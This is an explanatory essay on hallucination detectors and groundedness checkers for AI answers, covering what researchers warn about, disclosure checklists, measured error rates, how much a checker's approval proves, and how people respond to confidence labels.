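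Research on automated fact-checking often leaves out how its systems should be used. Schlichtkrull and colleagues read the introductions, and in some cases the abstracts, of 100 highly cited papers and recorded who was supposed to use each system, how, and for what purpose. Most of the papers presented their work as a way to limit misinformation, but 56% described its intended use only vaguely. In 31%, a system would identify possible misinformation, but the paper did not explain what would happen next. The options include deleting the post, adding a warning and sending it to a journalist, which have very different consequences.

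One of Schlichtkrull and colleagues' examples is a 2017 paper by Wang that introduced a collection of 12,836 short statements labelled for truthfulness. The paper's introduction describes the damage caused by fake news, but not who would use a system trained on the collection, or how. Papers named the intended users about half the time when they described a clear use, and 7% of the time or less when the description was vague.

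Even a clear plan for using a checker may not work. Half of the proposals for automated content moderation involved directly removing posts that a program classified as false. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite evidence that removal can push a message onto other platforms or attract more attention to it. None of the vague descriptions cited research showing that the proposed use would work, and only 18% of the clear ones did.

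Newer papers have more modest goals. *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 papers on automated fact-checking from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 7.8% aimed at full automation, compared with 22.0% in the earlier study, and 27.5% aimed to assist human fact-checkers, compared with 18.0%. But vague goals became more common. These changes are approximate because a language model classified the papers this time, and its labels overlapped by only about 35% with those people had given to a set of already labelled papers.

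This criticism applies to any researcher or company that presents a groundedness checker as a defence against misinformation in general. They need to explain who would run the tool on a propagandist's text, what reference text that person would use, and why the response to a flag would reduce the number of people who believe the claim. Sellers who don't present their checkers this way can fairly say that the criticism is not about them. Their customers are companies that run chatbots, and the product documentation describes what can happen after a flag, such as blocking or rewriting the answer.

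### Detection as a backstop

The technology columnist Cringely (2026), in *Detection is not a strategy*, objects to relying on detectors even for accidental errors. Cringely argues that a detector needs the right answer to recognise a wrong one, and that a company with a system that had the right answer could use it to answer the question.

Cringely compares detection to factory inspection. After the Second World War, some Japanese factories made vacuum tubes under such poor conditions that they threw away 90% of them. Inspectors could remove the bad tubes, but the factories needed a better process to stop making them. On this view, a detector may be useful as a backstop or a monitor, but the main effort should go into building systems that can detect and indicate the limits of their own knowledge. Cringely discloses having co-founded 2Brains, a company that takes this approach.

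Part of the argument is too strong. Looking something up can be much easier than writing a correct answer, so an imperfect language model can still be a useful checker. A reader who commented on the column pointed out that Scrabble players do not need to know every word to settle a challenge, because they can use a dictionary. Similarly, a checker does not need to know any law to find out that a court case does not exist.

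A checker needs an accurate source to compare claims against, and for contested news there may not be one. Cringely's alternative, a system that answers only from approved documents, has the same problem. It will repeat any errors in those documents, just as a checker that relies on them will approve the errors. It may also refuse to answer too often, as the clinical tool SmartGuideline did.

Cringely's other objection is that the errors a detector misses will be the most convincing ones. If a detector hypothetically caught 95% of falsehoods, one in twenty would still get through. The column has no measurements to show that these would be the most convincing, but it is plausible for detectors that judge an answer partly by how it reads. It is less obvious for detectors that look up cases in court records, since an invented case will be missing from the records however believable its name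 is.

Defenders of groundedness checkers reply that they built them to catch accidental fabrication, such as an AI scribe inventing a dose, and that the transcript is a suitable reference text for this. They don't see a failure to stop deliberate misinformation as a fault in the checkers, because the checkers weren't designed for that purpose.

This reply supports checking clinical notes and legal citations, but it weakens the case for checkers elsewhere. If checkers are only for accidental fabrication, the harm done by propaganda is not a reason to deploy them, and running one does not fulfil whatever duty a deployer has to choose reliable sources. The benefit for news chatbots is also uncertain, because nobody knows how many of their errors are inventions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, had journalists assess more than 3,000 AI answers about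 the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a fifth had major accuracy problems, but that figure combines hallucinated details with outdated information. A groundedness checker might catch many of the invented details, but it could pass an outdated statement if the source page was equally outdated.

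## The view that a checker may only assist human review, and what it asks of those who publish one

Many researchers who build hallucination detectors are more cautious than either the advocates or the critics. They usually write in their papers that a detector should help a person review a text, not replace them. This warning tends to come after the results, in a short section on ethics or risks.

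### What the researchers warn about

Shapiro and colleagues call HALT, their detector based on token probabilities, an "assistive signal" for human verification. They advise against using HALT, or any current detector, where users might take a low hallucination score as a guarantee that the text is correct, because people tend to over-trust automated quality signals once these are part of their work. Taken literally, this advice would rule out many consumer products. They also want consumer products to tell users how uncertain the detector is.

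HALT's warning is mainly about a detector's mistakes. Oukelmoun and colleagues warn instead that relying on scores from HallDetect, their groundedness checker, could create "a false sense of security", because a text can match its source and still be false, as with the dose from the faulty leaflet.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) warn that deploying their detector in settings where it was never tested may create "a misleading sense of safety". The detector is a probe, a small classifier that uses a language model's internal states to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. They had three sets of questions, on trivia, school mathematics and medicine. When they trained the probe on two sets and tested it on the third, it did little better than chance when the third set was mathematics or medicine.

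*Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (Kaman, 2026) describes a detector that breaks an answer into links between words, such as the link between "crew" and "extinguish", and ranks them by risk so that a reviewer can start with the riskiest. Kaman writes that nobody should use it to certify an answer as true, because a link with a good score can still be wrong. The detector's confidence signal worked less well on emotionally loaded words, so Kaman asks reviewers to give claims containing them extra scrutiny.

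Similar warnings appear in work on testing detectors. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for comparing them, cautions against treating its scores as proof that a system is reliable or safe to deploy. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that handle images as well as text, lists as possible harms overconfidence in particular methods and developers building products before anyone has analysed the methods properly.

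Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *What are Models Thinking about?* that their study "does not involve significant ethical concerns", because it used public datasets and no live systems. That is a fair description of how they did the research, but it leaves out what could happen to someone who relies on the resulting detector. They report in their limitations section that signals which worked on one dataset often failed on another. Mrykhin and Malykh got a similar result and treated it as a reason to warn people.

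In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a concern that the other papers don't, which is that someone could misuse detection methods to "conceal model limitations". They don't explain how, but their own detector suggests one way. It passes an answer if the share of fragments it labels as suspect is no higher than a limit the deployer chooses. With the limit at 40%, every sound answer in one of their tests passed, but about 27% of the answers that passed contained hallucinations. A company could choose that setting and truthfully announce that its answers had passed a hallucination check.

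### What the warnings leave out

None of the four warnings from Shapiro, Oukelmoun, Mrykhin, Kaman and their colleagues gives separate error rates for different languages or groups of people. Three of the four groups acknowledge that they tested only English, and Shapiro and colleagues add that the patterns HALT relies on may differ in languages that split into tokens differently. Someone who wants to use a detector on Polish text, or on English by non-native writers, therefore can't learn from these papers how well it works.

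Where the statements mention privacy, they discuss the researchers' own data. Kaman notes that the study collected no personal data. Oukelmoun and colleagues say that their news articles, dialogue summaries and medical abstracts are not known to contain private information. Privacy would be a very different problem for a hospital that ran the same detectors on patients' notes.

All four call for a human to stay involved, but they don't specify who. A reviewer needs access to the source, enough knowledge to judge the claim, and time. Kaman comes closest, describing an engineer who deploys the detector and a reviewer with limited time. The fact-checking papers that Schlichtkrull and colleagues read were often just as vague.

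The statements also offer no way to report failures. The papers print their authors' email addresses, but nobody promises to collect error reports from users, publish them or withdraw a detector that turns out to work badly. Most code-hosting sites provide a public page where users can post mistakes. Keeping one takes much less work than running a support desk, which would be unreasonable to expect of a small research team.

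### What conferences require

Much of this research appears at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and the papers go through a shared peer-review service called ACL Rolling Review. Authors must fill in a checklist that asks whether they described the work's limitations, discussed its risks, specified the intended use of anything they created, and documented the languages and demographic groups it covers. The guidance on risks includes harm that arises when people use a technology as intended and it gives the wrong result, as when a checker makes a false acceptance.

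Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and a "no" is not by itself grounds for rejection. Papers that systematically lack either the information or a reason are rejected without review. ACL Rolling Review does not count the limitations and ethics sections towards the page limit, so lack of space does not justify an omission. Readers can also see the answers, because accepted papers at EMNLP 2025 and later ACL conferences include their completed checklists as an appendix, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

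Authors use this freedom differently. In four of seven published checklists from recent papers on hallucination detection, the teams answered that they had discussed risks. Three of these four papers come from teams that share several members: *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2026), *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) and *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025). The fourth is *Attention-guided Self-reflection for Zero-shot Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

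*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) and *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) answered "no". *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) answered that the question did not apply because the study "poses minimal risk". Seven papers are too few to show what is typical, but "not applicable" is hard to defend for any detector, since all of them can approve a false statement even when used as intended.

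NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, also makes authors complete a checklist. Its handbook, NeurIPS (2026), does not require a separate section on broader impacts, though authors should still consider possible harms. The handbook recommends that anyone who releases a model include its intended use and limitations in the licence. Under NeurIPS's *paper information checklist*, the abstract and introduction, which are the parts most people read, should state the paper's contributions and any important assumptions and limitations.

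These rules are about disclosure, so a team can follow them and still publish a detector that misses most hallucinations, as long as the team reports this in the paper.

### Whether a warning is enough

Researchers who publish a checker have a good argument that it is enough to warn clearly that the tool may only assist human review. They don't choose the threshold, the reference text or the reviewers, and they can't know who will download their code. A competent deployer who reads the warning has the information needed to decide responsibly. If researchers had to answer for every later use of their work, some would stop publishing, and others might become less candid about its weaknesses.

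However, the person who acts on a wrongly approved answer will probably never see the paper, and even a deployer may read little beyond the abstract and the installation instructions. HALT's abstract first calls detection "critical for safe deployment" and then reports that HALT matches or beats a detector about 30 times its size. It mentions none of the dangers that Shapiro and colleagues describe in the last section. It is somewhat awkward to open a paper by presenting a tool as a contribution to safe deployment and end it by warning against many deployments.

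Other abstracts show that disclosing a limit takes only a few words. Mrykhin and Malykh write that transfer to substantially different datasets "remains difficult". Kaman reports that a reviewer finds 60% of hallucinated links by checking only the riskiest fifth, so a careful reader can work out that the other 40% go unread.

Licences raise a similar problem. Mrykhin and Malykh describe their code as "intended for research use" and do not claim that the detector is ready for safety-critical settings. But they released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it, so the research-use statement is only a request. A company could legally put the probe in a medical product and omit the warning.

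A warning near the end of a paper therefore mostly fulfils researchers' duty to other researchers, who can be expected to look for it. Releasing working code creates a further duty, because the code will reach people who haven't read the paper. This duty should extend only to what the researchers control. They can put the main limitation in the abstract, repeat it beside the download link, and word the program's output carefully. A user who sees "no unsupported claims found in the document you supplied" learns much more about what the check did than one who sees "0.08" or "verified". The researchers don't control whether a hospital gives its clinicians enough time to review the results.

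### Reading what the checker approved

Shapiro and colleagues recommend that people review both flagged and unflagged text in safety-critical settings. Oukelmoun and colleagues also want human oversight, but they list as an advantage of HallDetect that reviewers "can focus only on flagged claims". A deployer can't follow both recommendations, and how useful the checker is depends largely on which one they choose.

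Kaman's results allow an estimate of how many hallucinations reviewers would find if they read only the riskiest text. About 7.4% of the links in the test data were hallucinated, so a batch of 1,000 links would contain about 74 bad ones. A reviewer who checked the 200 riskiest would find about 44 of them. Checking 200 at random would find only about 15, so the ranking roughly triples the number found. About 30 bad links would remain among the 800 unread ones.

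If the reviewer reads all 1,000 links, they at least have a chance to catch those 30 errors. The checker then saves much less time, though it can still show the reviewer where to look most carefully. Full review is realistic for a clinical note, but not for a public chatbot that answers thousands of questions an hour. The only person who reads those answers is the user, who probably asked because they didn't know.

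Reviewers can also read a false claim and fail to catch it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. People can suspect that an answer needs checking and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises experiments in which help from a language model made people better at verifying claims, but worse when the model was convincingly wrong. A checker's approval of a plausible false claim could easily have the same effect.

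According to the same summary, explanations reduced overreliance when they made verification easier, but not when they merely looked authoritative. This suggests that a detector assists reviewers better when it helps them check the answer. HALT gives one probability for a whole answer, which leaves the reviewer to find the problem. HallDetect shows the passages that support or contradict each claim. Kaman's detector also gives some indication of whether the source contradicts a claim or never mentions it. If the source contradicts the claim, the reviewer can compare the claim with the passage, but if the source never mentions it, they need to look elsewhere.

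When nobody can read everything, a deployer can at least have someone read a random sample of what the checker approved. In the example above, a sample of 80 from the 800 unread links would contain about three errors. Correcting those three would leave 27, but the sample would show that nearly 4% of the unread links were wrong. Repeating it every month would show whether the checker was getting worse.

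The researchers' position works best when a reviewer has the source and enough time to read the whole text. Without such a reviewer, the phrase "human review" shouldn't reassure anyone. The checker is then operating as an automatic system, and the deployer has to defend it as one, with evidence that it does more good than harm at its actual error rate.

### The case for open release

Despite these risks, researchers have good reasons to publish their detectors. One is that outsiders can find faults the original team missed. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined leading detectors that use a language model's internal states. They found that good results on RAGTruth, a popular collection of AI answers with hallucinations marked by people, came largely from a spurious correlation in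 the data. Without that correlation, the detectors did no better than simple probes, and on unfamiliar data they were close to random. Such work is much harder if the methods and data are secret. Kaman has made this scrutiny easier by releasing the code and every score behind the paper's results.

Another reason is that open detectors can be cheap and private to run. HallDetect runs on a single consumer graphics card, so a clinic or a local newspaper could check documents on its own computer, without paying for each check or sending the text to another company.

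Open release also makes mistakes easier. Each copy of HALT is trained for one language model, and when Shapiro and colleagues tried it on another model's probabilities, it did little better than guessing. Someone who downloaded the wrong copy would still get normal-looking scores. Anyone who has a detector can also keep adjusting a text, or a model, until it passes, even if the result is no more accurate.

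For most detectors, the benefits of openness seem to outweigh the risks. A private detector can also give false reassurance, and outsiders have fewer ways to discover it. The NeurIPS handbook reserves controlled access for models with a high risk of misuse, and a small groundedness checker is unlikely to be one of them. But the code should come with clear instructions about which language model or kind of document it suits, and the program could refuse to run, or at least display a warning, when someone uses it with a different one.

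### A model disclosure

Most of what the warnings leave out would fit on half a page. Suppose a team releases Tally, an imaginary checker that compares AI-written hospital discharge summaries with patients' records. The notice beside the download link could read as follows, with invented figures:

1. An approval means that Tally found support for a claim in the patient's record. The record may be wrong, and Tally does not look for missing information.
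2. Tally is for clinicians who know the patient and can open the record. Do not use it to delete or rewrite text automatically.
3. In a test on 2,000 claims, Tally approved 50 of the 200 unsupported claims and flagged 90 of the 1,800 supported ones. About one approval in 35 was wrong.
4. For patients who used an interpreter, it approved 24 of 60 unsupported claims, compared with 26 of 140 for other patients. All the summaries were in English, and nobody has tested Tally in another language.
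5. Read the whole summary before signing it, including the claims that Tally approved.
6. Tally runs on the hospital's own computers, sends no text elsewhere and keeps no copy after the check.
7. Report wrong verdicts on the project's public error page, without patient details. The developers review reports every month and list confirmed faults beside the download link.

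## Error rates and how much an approval proves

The imaginary Tally approves a quarter of unsupported claims, and the best real checkers do only slightly better. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports a checker's results on LLM-AggreFact, a public test of 29,320 claims that people have compared with a source document. On average across the test's eleven datasets, the checker approved 22.8% of the unsupported claims and flagged 18.1% of the supported ones.

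Leaderboards usually combine these rates into balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims approved and the share of unsupported claims flagged. Guessing scores 50%. GauntletScore reached 79.5% in November 2026, level with the best system on the leaderboard. The top five published systems were within about a point of each other. Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells GauntletScore, but they released its verdict on every claim so that others can check the score.

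Balanced accuracy can hide important differences in how many unsupported claims a detector approves. GauntletScore puts each claim to two or three language models from different companies and combines their answers. One of those models scored 77.9% on its own, less than two points below the combined system, but it approved 33.4% of the unsupported claims. Its score was still close because it flagged fewer supported claims.

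Results also vary with the material. GauntletScore caught 91% of the unsupported claims in RAGTruth but only 60% in ExpertQA, which uses questions written by experts. It caught 33 of 57 news summaries that were mostly right but had one wrong detail.

Results were much better in a smaller test, reported in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026). Gemini-3 Flash missed none of the 46 claims that a human annotator judged unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. The sample had roughly equal numbers of claims that Gemini had approved and flagged, so it contained only about 50 Gemini approvals. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Gemini's approvals are always right. Even if 6% of them were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain no errors about one time in 20.

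Two checkers can also judge the same text very differently. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) tested two on 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%. They disagreed on more than a fifth of the claims, so whether a reader saw an approval would often have depended on which checker the company used.

### Unfamiliar material

*OpenHalDet* compares 16 research detectors on 17 datasets, using answers from four language models. Most of the detectors look for signs of guessing and do not compare the answer with a reference text. The benchmark scores them by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. A detector that assigned scores at random would get 0.5.

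The best detector for each of the four language models averaged between 0.75 and 0.78, but scores depended heavily on the task. SAPLMA, a detector that reads a model's internal states, scored 0.93 on tasks where the model had to call other software and 0.67 on news summaries. No detector scored above 0.70 on the summaries with any of the models. Scores also varied with the language model. Another detector averaged 0.78 with one Llama model and 0.64 with a smaller one, even though the researchers had trained it separately for each.

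These scores may be slightly too high. OpenHalDet uses the test data to decide whether a high or a low number from a detector counts as suspicious, which a deployer who doesn't know the right answers couldn't do. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the labels, so some of them may be wrong. The researchers warn against treating the scores as proof of safety, and the use of AUROC is another reason not to. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers. It doesn't set a threshold for approving them, so it can't show how many approved answers would be wrong.

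The probe that Mrykhin and Malykh built did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. With two larger Qwen models, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.87 on the kind of question it was trained on. On unfamiliar kinds, its AUROC was 0.63 for trivia, 0.53 for medicine and 0.52 for mathematics. The second experiment used a different language model, so these figures don't measure the drop exactly.

### A dropped "not" or a changed digit

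Many errors in standard tests are whole invented sentences, but a single wrong digit can do just as much harm and may be harder to notice.

In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 inserted one error into each of 239 correct answers about meetings. An automated evaluator caught 219 of the errors (92%), including 93 of the 95 that attributed a statement to the wrong speaker. Of the 20 it missed, 14 were changed numbers, typically with one digit altered.

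Detectors can also miss a much larger change to a number. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that MedGemma 27B, a medical language model, missed four of nine cases in which the prescribed dose was ten times too high. Nine cases is a very small sample, and the models in the study were generally better at spotting wrong doses than omitted steps.

In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) added one "not" to each of 1,950 statements, which made true ones false and false ones true. On question answering, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77% to 55%; guessing would get 50%. The models tended to call the negated statements hallucinations, so many of the errors were probably true statements wrongly flagged.

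Detectors also approve wrong answers. In an informal test, CodeCut's *Stop Treating Your RAG Grounding Score as a Safety Net* reversed the meaning of one statement in each of 100 sound answers. LettuceDetect, a small open-source checker, flagged 13 of the answers before the change and 17 after it.

Stronger models do better on at least some of these errors. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 93% of 130 swapped numbers in *C2-Faith* (2026), although the numbers were in steps of mathematical reasoning, not in answers based on a document. The weak results for "not" come from small models, which deployers can most easily afford to run on every sentence.

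Detectors can also miss changes in certainty. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) warns that its checker, RT4CHART, may treat a cautious statement and a confident one as equivalent. If a leaflet says that a drug may cause drowsiness, such a checker could approve the claim that the drug causes drowsiness.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

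Using several checkers can catch more errors. If three checkers each missed 20% of false claims and their mistakes were independent, only 0.8% of false claims would get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) found that different models' mistakes are often not independent. Zhou and Lin made 300 false claims by changing a number in true statements from FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia. Three small language models from different companies then judged the false claims without a reference text. The models unanimously accepted 19% of them, compared with about 7% expected if their mistakes were independent. For example, all three accepted that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on 14 July 2013, two days after the real date.

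Larger models had the same problem. Three of them unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small ones. When models share a misconception, their agreement adds little evidence, and a rule that sends only disagreements to a human misses these cases.

A reference text helped a lot. When given a correct one, the three small models accepted, by majority vote, all the true FEVER claims and none of those with a changed number. They also accepted none of another 300 claims in which Zhou and Lin had changed a name. These comparisons were easy because the reference text directly contradicted each false claim.

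The results were worse on a control set where the reference text didn't cover the error. Zhou and Lin took 300 true claims and added a contradiction to each, such as dates in an impossible order or a sum that didn't add up. One such claim might be "The bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 1925", checked against a text that gives the opening date but doesn't mention a closure. With the reference text, the panel accepted all 300 true claims but also 42 of the 300 corrupted ones, or 14%. Without it, the panel accepted only four corrupted claims but rejected almost half of the true ones.

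An earlier version of the paper gave the panel's false-acceptance rate on this set as zero. That figure came from a simulation that filled in the correct verdicts, and Zhou and Lin corrected it after running the real panel.

The wording of the question probably explains part of the 14%. The models had to answer "true" if the statement was consistent with the reference and "false" if the statement contradicted it. The reference doesn't contradict the bridge's closing date, so a model that followed the instruction literally could answer "true". Asking whether the reference supports every part of the statement should work better.

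But better wording may not solve the whole problem. Missing support is harder to detect than a contradiction, because no specific passage conflicts with the claim. The checker has to go through the whole text, and the parts of the claim that do match make it look sound. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested both cases on legal claims. One model, GLM-4.7, wrongly accepted 1.2% of the claims that the source refuted and 9.6% of those it didn't mention. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 48.8% of the unmentioned claims. Invented details are often unmentioned too, since a model that makes up a fact is usually filling a gap in its source.

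Many of these tests also give the checker the right document, which a deployed system has to find first. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), language models were 14 to 22 percentage points more accurate with evidence selected by people than with the results of a simple search. Poor searches may mainly cause checkers to flag true claims. When Zhou and Lin replaced the correct scientific abstracts with search results, their system accepted four of 190 false claims instead of three, but the share of true claims it accepted fell from 51% to 33%.

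### From an error rate to an approval

The share of approvals that are wrong depends on both the detector's false-acceptance rate and how many of the claims it checked were unsupported. A false-acceptance rate of 14% therefore does not mean that 14% of approvals are wrong.

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 claims, of which 100 (10%) are unsupported. A checker that performs as Zhou and Lin's panel did on the control set approves all 900 supported claims and 14 of the 100 unsupported ones. It therefore gives 914 approvals, and the share that are wrong is

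$$\frac{14}{914} \approx 1.5\%$$

Checking has reduced the share of unsupported claims from 10% to 1.5%, which is a large improvement. But an answer usually contains more than one claim. If an answer has 20 approved claims and the errors are independent, each claim has a 98.47% chance of being supported, and the chance that all 20 are supported is

$$0.9847^{20} \approx 0.73$$

There is therefore about a 27% chance that at least one is unsupported.

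The source may also be wrong. If each source statement has a 2% chance of being false, an approved claim is both supported and true with probability 0.9847 × 0.98 ≈ 0.965. For 20 claims, the chance that this holds for all of them is

$$0.965^{20} \approx 0.49$$

So there is roughly an even chance that the answer contains at least one false claim, even though the checker approved every sentence. This estimate slightly overstates the risk, because it counts every unsupported claim as false, and some will happen to be true.

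The starting rate of 10% is an assumption. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, about 1.5% of sentences contained hallucinations. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, at least 20% of the claims in every set-up had no support in the documents. The table shows how much the starting rate matters. It leaves out errors in the sources. The middle column uses the error rates from Zhou and Lin's control set, and the right-hand column uses GauntletScore's averages.

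| Claims unsupported before checking | Checker approves 14% of unsupported claims and all supported ones | Checker approves 23% of unsupported claims and 82% of supported ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.3% of approvals wrong; 6% of 20-claim answers affected | 0.6% of approvals wrong; 11% of answers affected |
| 10% | 1.5% of approvals wrong; 27% of answers affected | 3.0% of approvals wrong; 46% of answers affected |
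| 20% | 3.4% of approvals wrong; 50% of answers affected | 6.5% of approvals wrong; 74% of answers affected |

A detector's approval is most trustworthy when the chatbot was already reliable, but its flags are less trustworthy then because there are few real errors to find. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that check citations, estimates that if 2% of citations are hallucinated, about one in every six to ten citations flagged by the most precise language models is actually hallucinated.

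The figures for whole answers assume that errors are independent, but they probably cluster. One outdated page can supply several claims, and a document that causes one checking error may cause others. With 1.5% of approvals wrong, a 20-claim answer contains 0.31 unsupported claims on average, however they are distributed. If unsupported claims always came in groups of three, about 10% of answers would be affected instead of 27%. If whole answers went wrong together, only 1.5% would be affected, but every claim in them would be unsupported.

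Errors in the sources can cluster too. If each answer came from a single page, and 2% of pages were false throughout, the chance of at least one false claim in an answer would be about 28% instead of 50%. Fewer answers would contain errors, but those that did would contain more of them. Someone who finds one mistake in an approved answer therefore has more reason to doubt the rest.

### What an approval means

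The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an approval indicates that a claim is supported. It is the share of supported claims that the checker approves, divided by the share of unsupported claims that it approves. If the ratio is 1, an approval gives no evidence that a claim is supported, because the checker approves both kinds of claim equally often.

On Zhou and Lin's control set, an approval multiplies the odds that a claim is supported by 1 ÷ 0.14, or about 7. If the odds were 9 to 1 before the check, an approval raises them to about 64 to 1. Hobbs and Hinson's results give a factor of about 9 for RAGTruth but only 1.5 for ExpertQA, although a user would see the same green tick in both cases. On material like ExpertQA, an approval would reduce the chance that a claim is unsupported from 10% to about 7%.

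Some approvals also deserve more trust than others from the same checker. GauntletScore's first two models confidently agreed that 5,911 claims were supported, and only 1.3% of those approvals were wrong, compared with about 5.6% of all its approvals on the test, as calculated from its published error rates. The two models' agreement may have been more reliable than that of Zhou and Lin's models because they had the source document, while Zhou and Lin's judged from memory. A deployer could reserve its strongest label for claims that both models confidently approve, though these made up only a fifth of the claims tested.

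A deployer can honestly say that an approval means a program compared a claim with a particular text and judged that the text supports it. If someone has measured the program's errors on similar material, the deployer can also say how often such approvals are wrong. Without that measurement, nobody knows whether the ratio is closer to 9 or to 1.5. For the chatbot whose approved 20-claim answers have a 27% chance of containing an unsupported claim, an honest label would read: "Our checker found support for all 20 statements in the documents it searched. In about one in four answers like this, at least one statement is unsupported. We have not checked whether the documents are correct."

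## Whether people read an approval as a guarantee of accuracy

An honest label helps only if people read it the way the deployer means it. Someone who takes a green tick to mean "this is true" may stop looking for errors. Many builders of detectors warn about this false reassurance.

An approval from a good checker is evidence that a claim is supported, so readers are right to trust the claim more after seeing it. Reassurance is false only when trust rises more than the evidence justifies. If people in an experiment trust labelled text more, that alone doesn't show that they trust it too much.

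### What people take "high confidence" to mean

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) ran interviews, a survey and an experiment on the confidence ratings and source links that chatbots can show beside an answer, in *When Should I Trust This?* This is the largest recent study of how people respond to such labels. None of the labels used the word "verified", and a confidence rating is not a checker's verdict, but the two look much alike to a reader.

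The eight interviewees were Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. They looked at mock-ups of a chatbot conversation about a medicine's side effects, in which one answer had a high-confidence rating and the next a low one. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the ratings meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

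One 23-year-old went further, reasoning that if the chatbot was very confident, "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". This is a clear example of false reassurance, although it is one person's remark. A 17-year-old used the rating to decide "how much research I should put in myself". Designers would probably welcome this because a low rating would prompt him to check the answer, but a high rating would also give him a reason not to.

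The survey suggests that most people do some checking. Of 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did and 1.4% said they always did. They mostly searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common methods.

About four in five respondents had noticed a false answer in the previous month, so they had reason to be wary. Yet the average response to "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise" was 3.10 on a five-point scale, near the midpoint. The answers are self-reported, and people may be more careful in a questionnaire than in daily life.

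### How much a label changes belief

In the experiment, each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were correct and others were wrong. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct one. Each answer came with one of five kinds of indicator or none, and participants rated its accuracy from 1 to 5.

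Among people who saw a confidence rating, answers marked high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label affected people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was correct.

Warren and colleagues put high-confidence labels on both right and wrong answers. They found no interaction between the label and correctness, so they saw no sign that people discounted the label when the answer was wrong. If the two effects add together, a wrong answer with a high-confidence label would score almost the same as a right answer with a low-confidence label (about 3.69 and 3.70).

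Both effects are small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. The 3.62 is also the score for answers with a low-confidence label, not for answers without a label. When the researchers combined high and low ratings and compared each kind of indicator with no indicator, they found no significant difference in perceived accuracy. Part of the gap may therefore come from the intended effect of low-confidence labels, which is to make people more doubtful.

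People rated medical answers lower than the others, at 3.60 compared with about 3.74. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence labels also had less effect on medical questions, but they found no significant difference in how much the labels changed perceived accuracy.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer had been right. Trust in the chatbot fell by an average of 1.42 points when people learned it had been wrong, and the differences between the indicators disappeared. Across both right and wrong answers, trust fell more after a high-confidence label (0.57 points) than after a low-confidence one (0.41). A company whose labels often proved wrong would probably lose trust, but only among readers who found out.

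These results come from a single screenshot, and participants had no decision to make. A small change in a rating might not affect what someone does, or it might stop an undecided person from checking.

An earlier study, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024), found larger changes in trust. Its participants, 104 employees of a technology company, saw an AI answer about Beyoncé's films next to the source paragraph. About half of the answer was wrong. They first saw the answer plain, and then with colours or numbers that marked which parts agreed with the source. All six versions of the marking raised average trust in the system, from 2.63 to between 3.21 and 3.62 on a seven-point scale.

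Much of that increase is reasonable, because the displays marked the errors correctly and a system that points out its errors is more useful. The 17 people who had first rated the answer accurate lowered their trust when they saw the errors marked.

Two other displays only linked the answer to passages in the source. Participants found the answer harder to check with these displays than without them, but their trust still rose, to 3.40 with one and 3.23 with the other. This looks much more like false reassurance. However, everyone saw the plain version first, so some of the increase may be due to the order.

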